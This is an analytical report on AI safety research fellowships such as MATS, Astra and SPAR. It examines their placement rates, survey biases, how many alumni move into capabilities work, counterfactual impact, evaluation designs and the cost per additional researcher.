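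Employers seem to value fellowships. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AI suggested ways for job hunters to build their skills. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by five fellowships: Talos (a European policy programme), MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people involved in hiring described screening candidates partly for signs that they knew the community, such as joining its events or programmes. If this is common, fellows have an advantage over equally able outsiders and should make up a larger share of hires than of applicants.

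### The other routes

The most obvious alternative to a fellowship is to apply directly for a job. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) draws on three years of AI safety and security vacancies from 80,000 Hours' job board, or about 1,200 a year. MATS took fewer than 200 fellows a year over that period, so its fellows could have filled only a small share of these vacancies. The number of vacancies isn't the same as the number of hires, though, and many were for jobs that research fellowships don't train people for.

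Experienced people often try this route, and many find it slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 18 professionals trying to move into the field, in a group averaging about 15 years of experience. One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Headhunters help some people avoid this. 80,000 Hours' headhunting service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, according to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026). That is a small number compared with MATS, but demand is rising, and the service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter.

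Universities probably supply far more people than these services do, although nobody has a good count. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd advised many would-be researchers to stay in academia and finish a PhD, because fellows with research experience do much better in MATS. About 15% of its fellows already have a doctorate. Anyone surveying hires by route would have to decide whether to credit the university or the fellowship for these fellows, and it would often make sense to credit both.

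Donors also fund academics directly. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months for technical research, more than three times MATS's yearly funding. Applicants could ask for salaries, computing costs, or money to start a university lab or a new organisation, usually between $50,000 and $5 million. The call welcomed experts who had barely thought about safety. A machine-learning professor who used one of these grants to switch to safety research and hire two students would add three people to the field without any of them doing a fellowship.

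Mathematicians have a similar choice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends MATS and SPAR to newcomers who want a mentor for a first project, but it also lists research institutes, grantmakers and open problems that mathematicians can start on by themselves. Established mathematicians have little need for a training programme, and Tsimerman's institute seems designed for them.

Frontier labs recruit through fellowships as well as from one another. Anthropic has probably hired about 70 of its own fellows, but no donor paid for their training, so these hires aren't evidence of what donors' grants achieved. In the argument over METR's staff, one participant named 21 people at Anthropic who had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine more who had done safety work full-time in universities or non-profits. The participant expected about two of the names to be wrong.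 These moves added to Anthropic's safety staff but did not enlarge the field.

Coefficient Giving now wants some staff at frontier AI companies to leave and start their own projects. It believes many of them could do more good that way, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. A safety researcher who left a lab for one of these projects would fill a job funded by the new money, but the number of safety researchers would grow only if the lab hired a replacement from outside the field.

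## Where do fellows work afterwards?

Most former fellows who have been traced work in AI safety. The programmes' main figures are around 75 to 80%, while those from smaller follow-ups range from 61% to 95%. Many fellows go to non-profits, some to frontier labs and some to universities. Estimates of the share who help make AI more capable run from about 1% to 9%.

| People covered | When | Rate | What counted |
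|---|---|---|---|
| 72 MATS alumni, cohorts up to Summer 2023 | 2024 | 78% | Work or internships on alignment, or independent alignment research |
| 18 fellows from a MATS extension | December 2024 | 61% | Full-time AI safety work |
| 647 LinkedIn profiles, nine fellowships | Summer 2025 | about 80% | The compiler's judgement |
| 106 MATS alumni | Third quarter of 2025 | 95% | Work at an AI safety organisation |
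| MATS alumni from before 2025 | About 2025 | 80% | AI safety or security |
| Astra's first cohort | 2026 | over 80% | Full-time AI safety roles |
| MATS alumni from before 2026 | Late 2026 | 75% | AI alignment, transparency and security |

### Who gets counted

The best-documented rate of fellows going on to work in AI safety comes from MATS, which surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in early to mid 2024. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. About 35 respondents were working or interning on alignment or AI control (ways of keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), and another 21 or so were researching alignment independently. Together, these two groups made up 78% of respondents.

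More than 80 alumni didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true rate was about 36%, and if all of them did, it was about 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer the survey, so 78% is probably too high.

The 95% in the table has a bigger problem of this kind. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, received replies from 123 of them, a little over a quarter, and analysed 106. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent. The table in the MATS analysis implies that about 101 of the 106 worked at AI safety organisations, but the text gives a range of 50 to 80% or more across cohorts. Another column implies that 81% worked at frontier labs, which is hard to believe. It would be unwise to rely on this survey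 for precise figures.

Results for the Winter 2023–24 cohort may depend heavily on who responded. About five months after the cohort's extension ended, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 people who had taken part. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no paid work. In the 2025 survey, nine of the ten respondents from the same cohort worked at AI safety organisations. Some of the cohort had probably found jobs since the follow-up, but people still looking may also have ignored the survey.

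Data from public profiles don't depend on who answers a survey, but they miss people who don't list their fellowship. The largest such dataset covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Its compiler estimates that this is a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, it has 218 profiles, about half of the 446 alumni the programme counted. People who have left AI safety may well drop the fellowship from their profiles. A commenter pointed out that senior people might also remove it, to get fewer cold messages, but thought this was less common.

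The compiler found that about 80% of these people were working in AI safety. The compiler used AI tools and quick personal judgements, without a formal definition, and described the result as only a rough indication. It matches MATS's own figure of 80%, but both methods probably miss people who left, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Among the 18 people MATS followed up with after the 2024 extension, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. The placement rate could therefore be 61% or 83%, depending on whether the second group is counted.

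Leaving out independent researchers changes the figure even more, from 78% to 49% in the 2024 survey. Some independent researchers have a good project and a steady grant, while others are between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Whether fellows work independently or for a company matters to donors, because independent researchers often need another grant, whereas a fellow hired by a company costs donors nothing more.

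Surveys can also count a funded extension as a job. Of the 106 people in the 2025 survey analysis, 33 came from the Summer 2025 cohort, which was still in the programme or had only just finished it. The analysis counts 32 of them as working at AI safety organisations. A few may have found jobs that quickly, but most were probably describing the fellowship or its extension. Leaving out this cohort hardly changes the result, since the analysis also counts 69 of the other 73 people as working at such organisations. The effect could be larger in future figures because most fellows now continue into a long extension. A rate measured soon after a cohort finishes could mostly reflect how many people MATS is still paying.

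The date of measurement also matters for Astra, a five-month fellowship at Constellation. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* states that over 80% of the first cohort are now working full-time in AI safety. A forum announcement, *Astra Fellowship*, says that 80% "landed" full-time roles after the programme. Someone who took a safety job and left the field a year later would count under the second wording but not the first. If both figures are right, few of those people have left, or others from the cohort have joined the field since.

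Anthropic publishes a narrower number, the share of its fellows that it hires itself. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), Anthropic announced in December 2025 that 40% of its first cohort had joined full-time, which means four to six hires from a pilot of 10 to 15 people. Anthropic had planned to start matching fellows with mentors in March 2025 for a six-month programme, so it probably made these hires within about three months of the programme's end.

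The rate has held up fairly well as the programme has grown, at over 35% across all past cohorts. Anthropic says it has also helped many more fellows into safety work elsewhere but doesn't give a number, so the share working anywhere in AI safety could be as high as MATS's.

Kairos, which runs SPAR, identified about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, but it hasn't published a placement rate. It had an AI agent search for former participants, checked each result by hand, and counted only people at organisations it considered committed to the mission, which is a stricter test than MATS seems to use. The 80 must be a small share of everyone Kairos has supported, since SPAR alone took about 300 people in one recent round. The low share doesn't show that SPAR trains people badly, because SPAR participants often have a degree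 to finish and Kairos's total also includes people from its programme for university group organisers.

### Why did MATS's rate fall from 80% to 75%?

MATS used to report that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked in the field, and it now reports 75% for its pre-2026 alumni. Besides the roughly 307 earlier alumni, the newer figure also covers everyone who finished in 2025, about 178 people by the cohort sizes given earlier.

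If 80% of the earlier alumni still work in AI safety, then only about 66% of the 2025 fellows can be doing so, since the overall rate is 75%. If 80% of the 2025 fellows work in the field, then about 24 of the earlier alumni must have left it, or one in ten of those who had worked in it.

Either is plausible. The 2025 fellows have had less time to find jobs, and those who followed the summer programme with a 12-month extension did not finish until the second half of 2026. They may also have faced more competition, because other programmes were growing quickly. But if MATS counts people in extensions as working in the field, recent cohorts should have raised the rate.

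The 2025 survey gives only weak evidence that older alumni are leaving AI safety organisations. In the two oldest cohorts it analysed, 18 of 20 respondents were at such organisations, compared with 83 of 86 in later cohorts. Because this leaves only two people in the older group and three in the later one who were not, the difference could easily be chance.

The change might also come from how MATS counts. The 80% referred to AI safety or security, while the 75% refers to "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The new wording matches MATS's current full name, Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, so it could be a new label for the same category or a slightly different test. MATS may also have traced more of its alumni the second time. If alumni who leave the field are harder to find, a more thorough search would lower the rate even if nobody had changed jobs. Nobody can tell which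 explanation is right unless MATS publishes both figures by cohort, with the number of alumni it couldn't trace.

### Fellows who do another fellowship

In the LinkedIn dataset, 72 people (11.1%) went on to another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. These groups include 139 people in total, so 13 must have done other fellowships both before and after.

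| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

MATS fellows were more than twice as likely to have done another programme beforehand as afterwards, and for ERA fellows it was the other way round. ERA therefore seems to be partly a stepping stone to other programmes, especially in governance. Thirteen people moved directly between ERA and GovAI, and another 13 moved directly between SPAR and MATS. The true share of fellows who had done an earlier fellowship is probably higher, because people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes on LinkedIn.

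The table also leaves out people who do the same fellowship twice. A commenter on the dataset found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. That is enough to explain why MATS has fewer alumni than places filled.

The compiler thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another programme. Others disagreed. Some compared fellowships to the internships a student might do at several companies before graduating, and some argued that one person may need six months to change careers while another needs only three. This defence seems fair, at least where the second programme offers a mentor or subject that the first didn't. One commenter wondered how many people come back mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

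Some people do more than one fellowship, which raises the cost of training each researcher, but not by much. The 647 people in the dataset did at least 799 fellowships, or about 1.2 each. If every programme cost the same, training one person would cost about a fifth to a quarter more than a single fellowship place.

Repeat fellowships also make it risky to add up the programmes' placement figures, because the same person can be counted twice. Someone who did ERA, then GovAI, then joined a think tank could appear in both programmes' figures. And if the compiler counted people in the middle of a second fellowship as working in AI safety, some of the 80% were still in training. But the effect on that figure can't be large, since only 11.1% did a later fellowship and most of them had presumably finished it.

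### Which employers hire them

No programme has published a full breakdown of where its fellows work, so this section relies on several partial sources. In the LinkedIn dataset, most of the people working in AI safety were at non-profits, and this group made up more than 40% of everyone in the dataset. The nine programmes include several that train people for policy work and one, Tarbell, that trains journalists, so a purely technical programme would probably send more of its fellows to companies.

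The most detailed account of individual outcomes covers the 18 people from MATS's 2024 extension. By December, six were doing independent research and four were pursuing doctorates. One had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research, and one was improving their skills at a company outside AI safety. MATS gives two figures for the share working at established employers, 6% at technical safety organisations and about 17% at "established orgs", so between one and three people had such jobs.

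These results fell well short of what fellows wanted. Nearly all of the 16 people who answered an earlier survey at the end of the extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and most of the cohort aimed for a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. One person joined a lab, but in a technical role outside safety. Fellows who planned to start or continue a doctorate succeeded more often.

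MATS described the three people without work as a partial failure in how it prepared fellows to leave. Some fellows had no backup plan when their first choice fell through, and others lacked the technical skills or research experience that employers wanted. Fellows from outside the US also worried about visas and the small number of jobs away from San Francisco. A group of 18 is too small to give a reliable unemployment rate, but five months is a long time to go without income after completing a selective programme.

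Frontier labs seem to have become a more realistic destination since then, at least for people who train with them. Anthropic has hired fellows from its own programme, and members of Astra's first cohort now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an advertisement for someone to lead its fellowship, Anthropic wrote that its fellows programme and similar ones had recently produced most of the new hires on its Alignment Science team. This is the clearest evidence so far that fellowships are a main route into at least one large safety team, though Anthropic didn't say how many of the hires came through programmes that donors fund.

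The share of fellows who go on to work in government is harder to measure. Constellation names the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the employers of Astra's first cohort, and several of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 were working on policy or considering it, but these sources don't give a percentage. A few alumni have also started organisations, such as Apollo Research and Timaeus.

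### How many work on capabilities

Some fellows go on to make AI systems more capable, which many people in AI safety think increases the danger. The lowest estimate of their share comes from the 2024 MATS survey, in which one respondent (1.4%) reported working or interning on capabilities.

MATS first reported 7%, or five people, then corrected the figure because two of the five hadn't finished the programme by the survey's cut-off and two others first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting those two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also replied late and weren't included.

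MATS quoted all three describing their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound much like capabilities work. When a reader asked whether safety jobs at labs counted as alignment, MATS said people in those jobs had generally classified them that way, though some had ticked both boxes.

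The LinkedIn dataset's compiler estimated that about 4.5% of the people in it, or around 30, worked at frontier labs but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. This only roughly measures how many do capabilities work, since some of the 30 may work on policy or security, and the estimate excludes anyone improving models at a smaller company.

A higher figure comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The commenter, apparently from MATS, wrote about "our alumni" and said that MATS's long-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 75% of alumni work in safety, this ratio implies that about 9%, or around 42 of the 446, work on capabilities.

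The 9% is probably closer to the truth for MATS than the 1.4%. It comes from career records, whereas the 1.4% comes from a voluntary survey, and alumni who had moved to a pretraining team might have been reluctant to tell a safety programme. The records are also more recent, so they may include people who switched after 2024. Still, it's unclear from the comment how MATS decided which jobs were capabilities jobs, and the distinction is often hard to draw.

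### Do jobs at frontier labs count as success?

Programmes generally count a safety job at a frontier lab as a success, and Constellation lists jobs at three labs among Astra's achievements. Some people in the field think such a job should count as a failure. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* worried that newcomers would have fewer chances to advance their careers. Another replied that it would be "a plus not a minus" if recruitment produced few new lab employees.

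This commenter's objection covers more than capabilities teams, because it holds that people tend to adopt their employer's priorities and that labs reward building more powerful systems. The commenter therefore judges a programme by whether it mostly sends people to places with those incentives or into jobs that mainly involve helping others understand what is happening with AI. By this standard, a safety researcher at a lab could count against a programme even if their work is excellent.

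A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* describes helping to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, at workshops called AIRCS between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was to persuade a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but concluded that it's risky to change the career of someone you barely know.

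The main defence of the programmes is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so each additional person makes more difference there. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from ten to one to seven to one. On this reasoning, the programme would have helped even though half its graduates went into capabilities. The commenter apparently from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher might make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though a figure of ten also seemed reasonable.

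The argument works only if the ratio between the two groups is what matters. If safety research needs a certain number of years, a better ratio might not make up for powerful AI arriving sooner. Another commenter suggested that methods that keep today's models well behaved might speed up model development but fail on much more capable models. Some people counted on the safety side could then be adding to the risk.

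Someone else objected that efforts to draw attention to AI risk had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might have done more harm than good. Bergal of Coefficient Giving replied that the same efforts had also created the movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Bergal thinks that without that movement, the world would have gained little time and would be less prepared for the same risks. Bergal also expects such efforts to speed up AI much less from now on, because so much money and talent goes into AI for other reasons.

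Bergal's second point is stronger, since nobody can check what would have happened without the early AI safety movement. Frontier labs employ thousands of people and can recruit worldwide, so around 42 MATS alumni, spread over several years, probably add little unless a few of them prove unusually important. The roughly 335 alumni in safety make a much bigger difference to their own small field. So if safety work at labs is useful, MATS's placements look good even with 9% of alumni in capabilities. Someone who thinks that safety teams mainly help labs build more powerful models would have to count many of those 335 people as contributing to capabilities too, and would count Anthropic's 35% against its fellowship.

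## How many fellows would have become researchers anyway?

Nobody has published a good measurement. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, Astra and Anthropic Fellows, and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Most of the public evidence is therefore what former fellows say about themselves. It suggests that MATS changed what many of its fellows did next, but that a good share were heading for AI safety before they applied.

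### Why a high placement rate proves little

MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for Summer 2026, and it tries to choose those most likely to succeed. Such people often do well without a fellowship. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 400 of the 2,200 applicants would have entered AI safety without MATS. If MATS chose its 120 fellows at random, about 22 would come from that group. If MATS and its mentors were very good at spotting such people, the number might be 90.

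In both cases, 96 of the 120 fellows might later work in the field, a placement rate of 80%. But the programme would have added 74 people to it in the first case and six in the second.

Selection clearly matters to some extent. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data from four cohorts to model which fellows went on to publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the models identified the one who published 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the models were tested on the same small groups used to build them. Still, some of the fellows' later success was predictable before the programme began. For the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was whether an applicant had already published.

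Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they might otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, and 13% mentioned doing it with a mentor. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24 and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. These answers cover only one winter. Someone working alone might have given up by the summer, and someone at a technology company might have moved into AI safety a year later.

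In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most important result, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have reached the field by themselves. That may be true, but they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they saw no other way to get a good mentor. So the result is better evidence that some fellows didn't need the stipend than that they didn't need MATS.

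### What former fellows say MATS did for them

The same survey asked alumni how MATS had affected their publications. According to MATS, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, and "possibly" could mean a small chance, so the figure is hard to use. Smaller shares said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), or had made their work much better (8%).

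Just over half of respondents (54%) had applied for at least one job and got past the first round of interviews. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. About half (49%) said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

The strongest claims are about new organisations. An alumnus, whom Kidd identifies as Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably would not have existed in any form. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, thought that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

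In its survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked what had produced these benefits:

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS's commentary ranks skill below connections and credentials, but skill has the highest of these counts. The commentary's ranking holds only if the résumé, connections and references are grouped together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. Respondents could apparently choose several answers, so those 75 mentions came from fewer than 75 people. The responses suggest that fellows valued the skills they learned as well as the connections and credentials they gained, but don't show which helped their careers more.

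Some alumni also described harm. In the 2024 survey, one thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. Another left feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. MATS published these comments without saying how common such experiences were.

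### Training, selection, certification and earlier entry

A former fellow who credits MATS with a job may have learned to do research there. But MATS may also have picked someone who would have succeeded anyway, an employer may have trusted MATS's judgement of the fellow, or the fellow may have got the same job sooner than they otherwise would have. These explanations can all be partly true, and testing each requires different evidence.

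To measure how much its training improves fellows' research ability, MATS could test them before and after the programme, with graders who don't know which answers came first. It would need to give the same tests to similar people who spent those months elsewhere, because people learn in ordinary jobs too. MATS already assesses research taste and technical skill in admissions, so it could repeat versions of those assessments at the end.

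If selection explains most of the placement rate, rejected applicants who were nearly as strong as the fellows should become researchers at about the same rate. This is the easiest explanation to check, because MATS knows who those applicants were.

Certification is harder to separate from training because fellows normally get both. One commenter on the audit suggested choosing fellows by lottery from equally strong finalists and giving those not chosen a certificate showing that they were finalists. If the certificate holders found jobs as quickly as the fellows did, certification would seem to matter more than training.

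Vetting can be worth paying for because it saves employers from finding and assessing candidates themselves. Thomas-Walters accepts this and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. But a credential can also get a fellow a job that would otherwise have gone to another capable candidate, which helps the fellow but adds nothing to the field.

In a reply to the audit, Kidd said MATS's main goal was to help people enter the field earlier. He argued that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time job at a safety organisation if they could get one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious. That is a good reason to think most fellows had no better offer at the time, but they might have had one a year later.

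If applicants who narrowly missed out on MATS reached AI safety jobs in the same numbers as fellows but a year later, MATS would have sped up fellows' entry to the field. If they never caught up, it would have added people to the field. A single follow-up can't distinguish between the two, so a programme would have to check on both groups several times over perhaps four or five years.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

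Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an admission cut-off. Scores are never perfectly accurate, so people close to the cut-off should be similar except that some got in. If the fellows then do better, the programme probably helped them. Researchers have used this method to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

Judgements of junior researchers seem noisy enough for this. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 of them early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. *MATS fellow selection* reports that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, although the figure for one cohort was 34%.

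The study would also be cheap, because programmes already have their applicants' scores and anyone can look up most people's jobs and papers. Thomas-Walters points out that programmes would need applicants' consent or a documented legal justification for using their data this way.

MATS has the most suitable data, but comparing applicants just above and just below its clearest cut-off would reveal almost nothing about the programme. The scores helped decide who went on to choose streams, but streams almost never ranked applicants who had only just got through, so very few people close to the cut-off, on either side, became fellows.

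The streams' own rankings are more useful. People on the waiting list who never got a place are an obvious comparison group. An evaluation would have to compare them mainly with the lowest-ranked fellows, since the top-ranked fellows were probably stronger to begin with. Mentors also want different things, so applicants who narrowly missed a place in one stream may not resemble those who narrowly missed one in another.

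One cohort would give only a rough answer. If 80% of 120 fellows and 60% of 63 people on the waiting list later worked in AI safety, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Four cohorts of this size would halve that margin. Thomas-Walters worried that individual programmes were too small for the method and suggested pooling their data, but counted 60 fellows at MATS, half as many as in its Summer 2026 cohort.

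Repeat applications are a bigger problem. MATS's analysis of returning applicants implies that 86 of the 188 people whom streams ranked for Summer 2026 (46%) had applied before, so some of those who narrowly miss one cohort will join a later one. Researchers would have to leave them in the comparison group, because moving them out would make the remaining rejected applicants look less successful. With some attendees in the comparison group, the measured effect would be smaller than the true effect of attending.

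Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. A MATS fellow who followed the summer programme with a 12-month extension might have only a month or two to find a job before that date. Checking after two or three years would be fairer, and anyone still on a fellowship stipend should be counted separately.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that a programme may get most of its value from its three best participants, who were never close to the cut-off. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments could be right about different fellows. Hobbhahn was already doing safety research before MATS, so a study that only counted people working in the field would find that MATS made no difference in his case.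 But if Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, then MATS made a very large difference. A good study would therefore count jobs, new organisations and important research, although the last two are rare enough that the results would be very uncertain.

Choosing fellows at random from the strongest applicants would give better evidence than using a cut-off. Kidd objected that MATS has only a few years before AI reaches human level, and that choosing even slightly worse fellows could waste its best mentors' time. Mentors also volunteer, and MATS can't make them accept people they don't want. These are serious objections to a lottery, but not to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

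None of the 17 programmes had published such a study. After the audit appeared, ML4Good released an impact assessment it had previously used for fundraising, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd said the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. He also said MATS was working on its own new impact analysis.

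Even a perfect comparison of applicants wouldn't show whom the employer could have hired instead. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow wouldn't otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Asking hiring managers who else was in the final round, and what they would have done without the fellow, would help test the second condition. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours reported that 15 of its headhunting placements involved a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

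### Earlier attempts to estimate the effect

AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in small teams with a research mentor, commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin checked the publication records of 101 people from three online camps for the resulting report, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024). They found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting work from the camp project itself. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

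A survey gave a wider range. Four of its 24 respondents, or 17%, called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research's final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. A programme could have advertised that figure as its success rate, but Arb credited the camp with a much smaller share. Although the two percentages come from different groups, they show how much a placement rate can differ from a counterfactual estimate. The gap could be different for MATS, which is longer and full-time.

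Arb assumed that a camp for 100 people would cost between $60,000 and $300,000. If the camp produces five or ten new researchers, that is $6,000 to $60,000 each, and Arb's middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. These figures depend on a judgement about eight people, without a comparison group, and some of the eight might have moved into AI safety anyway. Arb's directors were also alumni of the camp. But Holton, who led the investigation, had expected that almost nobody's path had changed, and was surprised to find several clear examples.

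In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measured programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A programme's benefit is the number of these years expected with it minus the number expected without it.

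Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains its method with an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, or 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years per student. Without the programme, the students have the same chance of becoming scientists but work on topics that don't help safety, so they contribute no research years. The benefit is 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million.

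The zero is an assumption, and if half of the students would have chosen safety research anyway, the benefit would fall to 5.8 years, or 29 years per $1 million. The full models adjust for ability, career stage and many other factors, but they also rely on the judgement of staff and people running programmes to estimate what would happen without the programme. The Center calls most of its inputs first-pass guesses.

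The Center for AI Safety's estimates varied enormously. It estimated 4.7 research years per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students, and 140 for a university student group. Its comparison of different kinds of field-building gave 29,000 for a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference. It's hard to believe that the event was 200 times as cost-effective as the student group. That estimate must depend heavily on how much the modellers assumed the event would change people's later research. None of the models covers MATS.

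### What an additional researcher costs

Coefficient Giving has judged some career programmes by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for their budget. A similar calculation for MATS divides its reported two-year grant of $23.6 million among about 400 fellows, roughly two years' intake at the 2025 rate, which gives $59,000 each. If 80% of them go on to work in AI safety, MATS spends $73,750 for every fellow who does.

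Dividing again by the share of those people who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field gives the cost of an additional researcher. The table uses three assumed shares. It also adds the cost of a six-month extension for 80% of fellows, using the monthly stipend ($7,680) and compute budget ($8,000) that MATS advertised for Autumn 2026.

| Share who wouldn't have entered otherwise | Grant only | Plus extension stipends | Plus stipends and full compute budget |
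|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $295,000 | $479,000 | $671,000 |
| 50% | $148,000 | $240,000 | $224,000 × 1.5 = $336,000 |
| 75% | $98,000 | $160,000 | $224,000 |

An additional researcher costs $336,000 at a 50% share with the full compute budget. A 12-month extension would double the amounts added in the last two columns.

The last column is probably too high. Many fellows won't spend their full compute budgets, and the reported grant probably pays for some extensions already, in which case the table counts that money twice. MATS's move to three cohorts a year could also spread the grant over more than 400 fellows. On the other hand, the table leaves out the value of mentors' unpaid time, as well as money from donors other than Coefficient Giving. In its 2024 alumni report, MATS thanked several of these donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantors, the Foresight Institute and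 donors on Manifund.

A 75% share looks optimistic, since between 24% and 37% of the Winter 2023–24 fellows thought they might have been doing alignment research that winter anyway, and some of the others might have entered the field later. The share could be even lower because employers might otherwise have hired someone equally good. If half of the fellows who found jobs wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, but half of their jobs would have gone to someone equally good, only about a quarter of the fellows who found jobs would be real additions to the field.

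Epoch AI spends roughly $300,000 per person a year, so even $671,000 is only a little more than two years' spending per person there. MATS could therefore be good value at a 25% share, provided the additional researchers are good and stay for many years.

Even if every fellow who enters the field would have done so anyway, MATS could add research by bringing them in sooner. If they enter six months sooner, the grant alone costs $147,500 for each extra year of research. The Center for AI Safety assumes that research loses 20% of its value for every year of delay. On that assumption, over a long career, bringing someone in a year early is worth about a fifth as much as adding a researcher who would never have entered the field. The fraction is higher if AI takes over research within a few years, because a year is then a larger part of the time a new researcher has to contribute.

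## What research do fellows produce?

Fellows mostly produce papers, along with some software, policy research and new organisations. MATS counts more than 215 research publications over the past four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each.

Around the start of 2026, MATS reported over 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Citations have since more than doubled, while the number of papers has grown by less than half. Most of the new citations probably went to older papers, since new papers take time to be cited, though MATS may also have changed what it counts.

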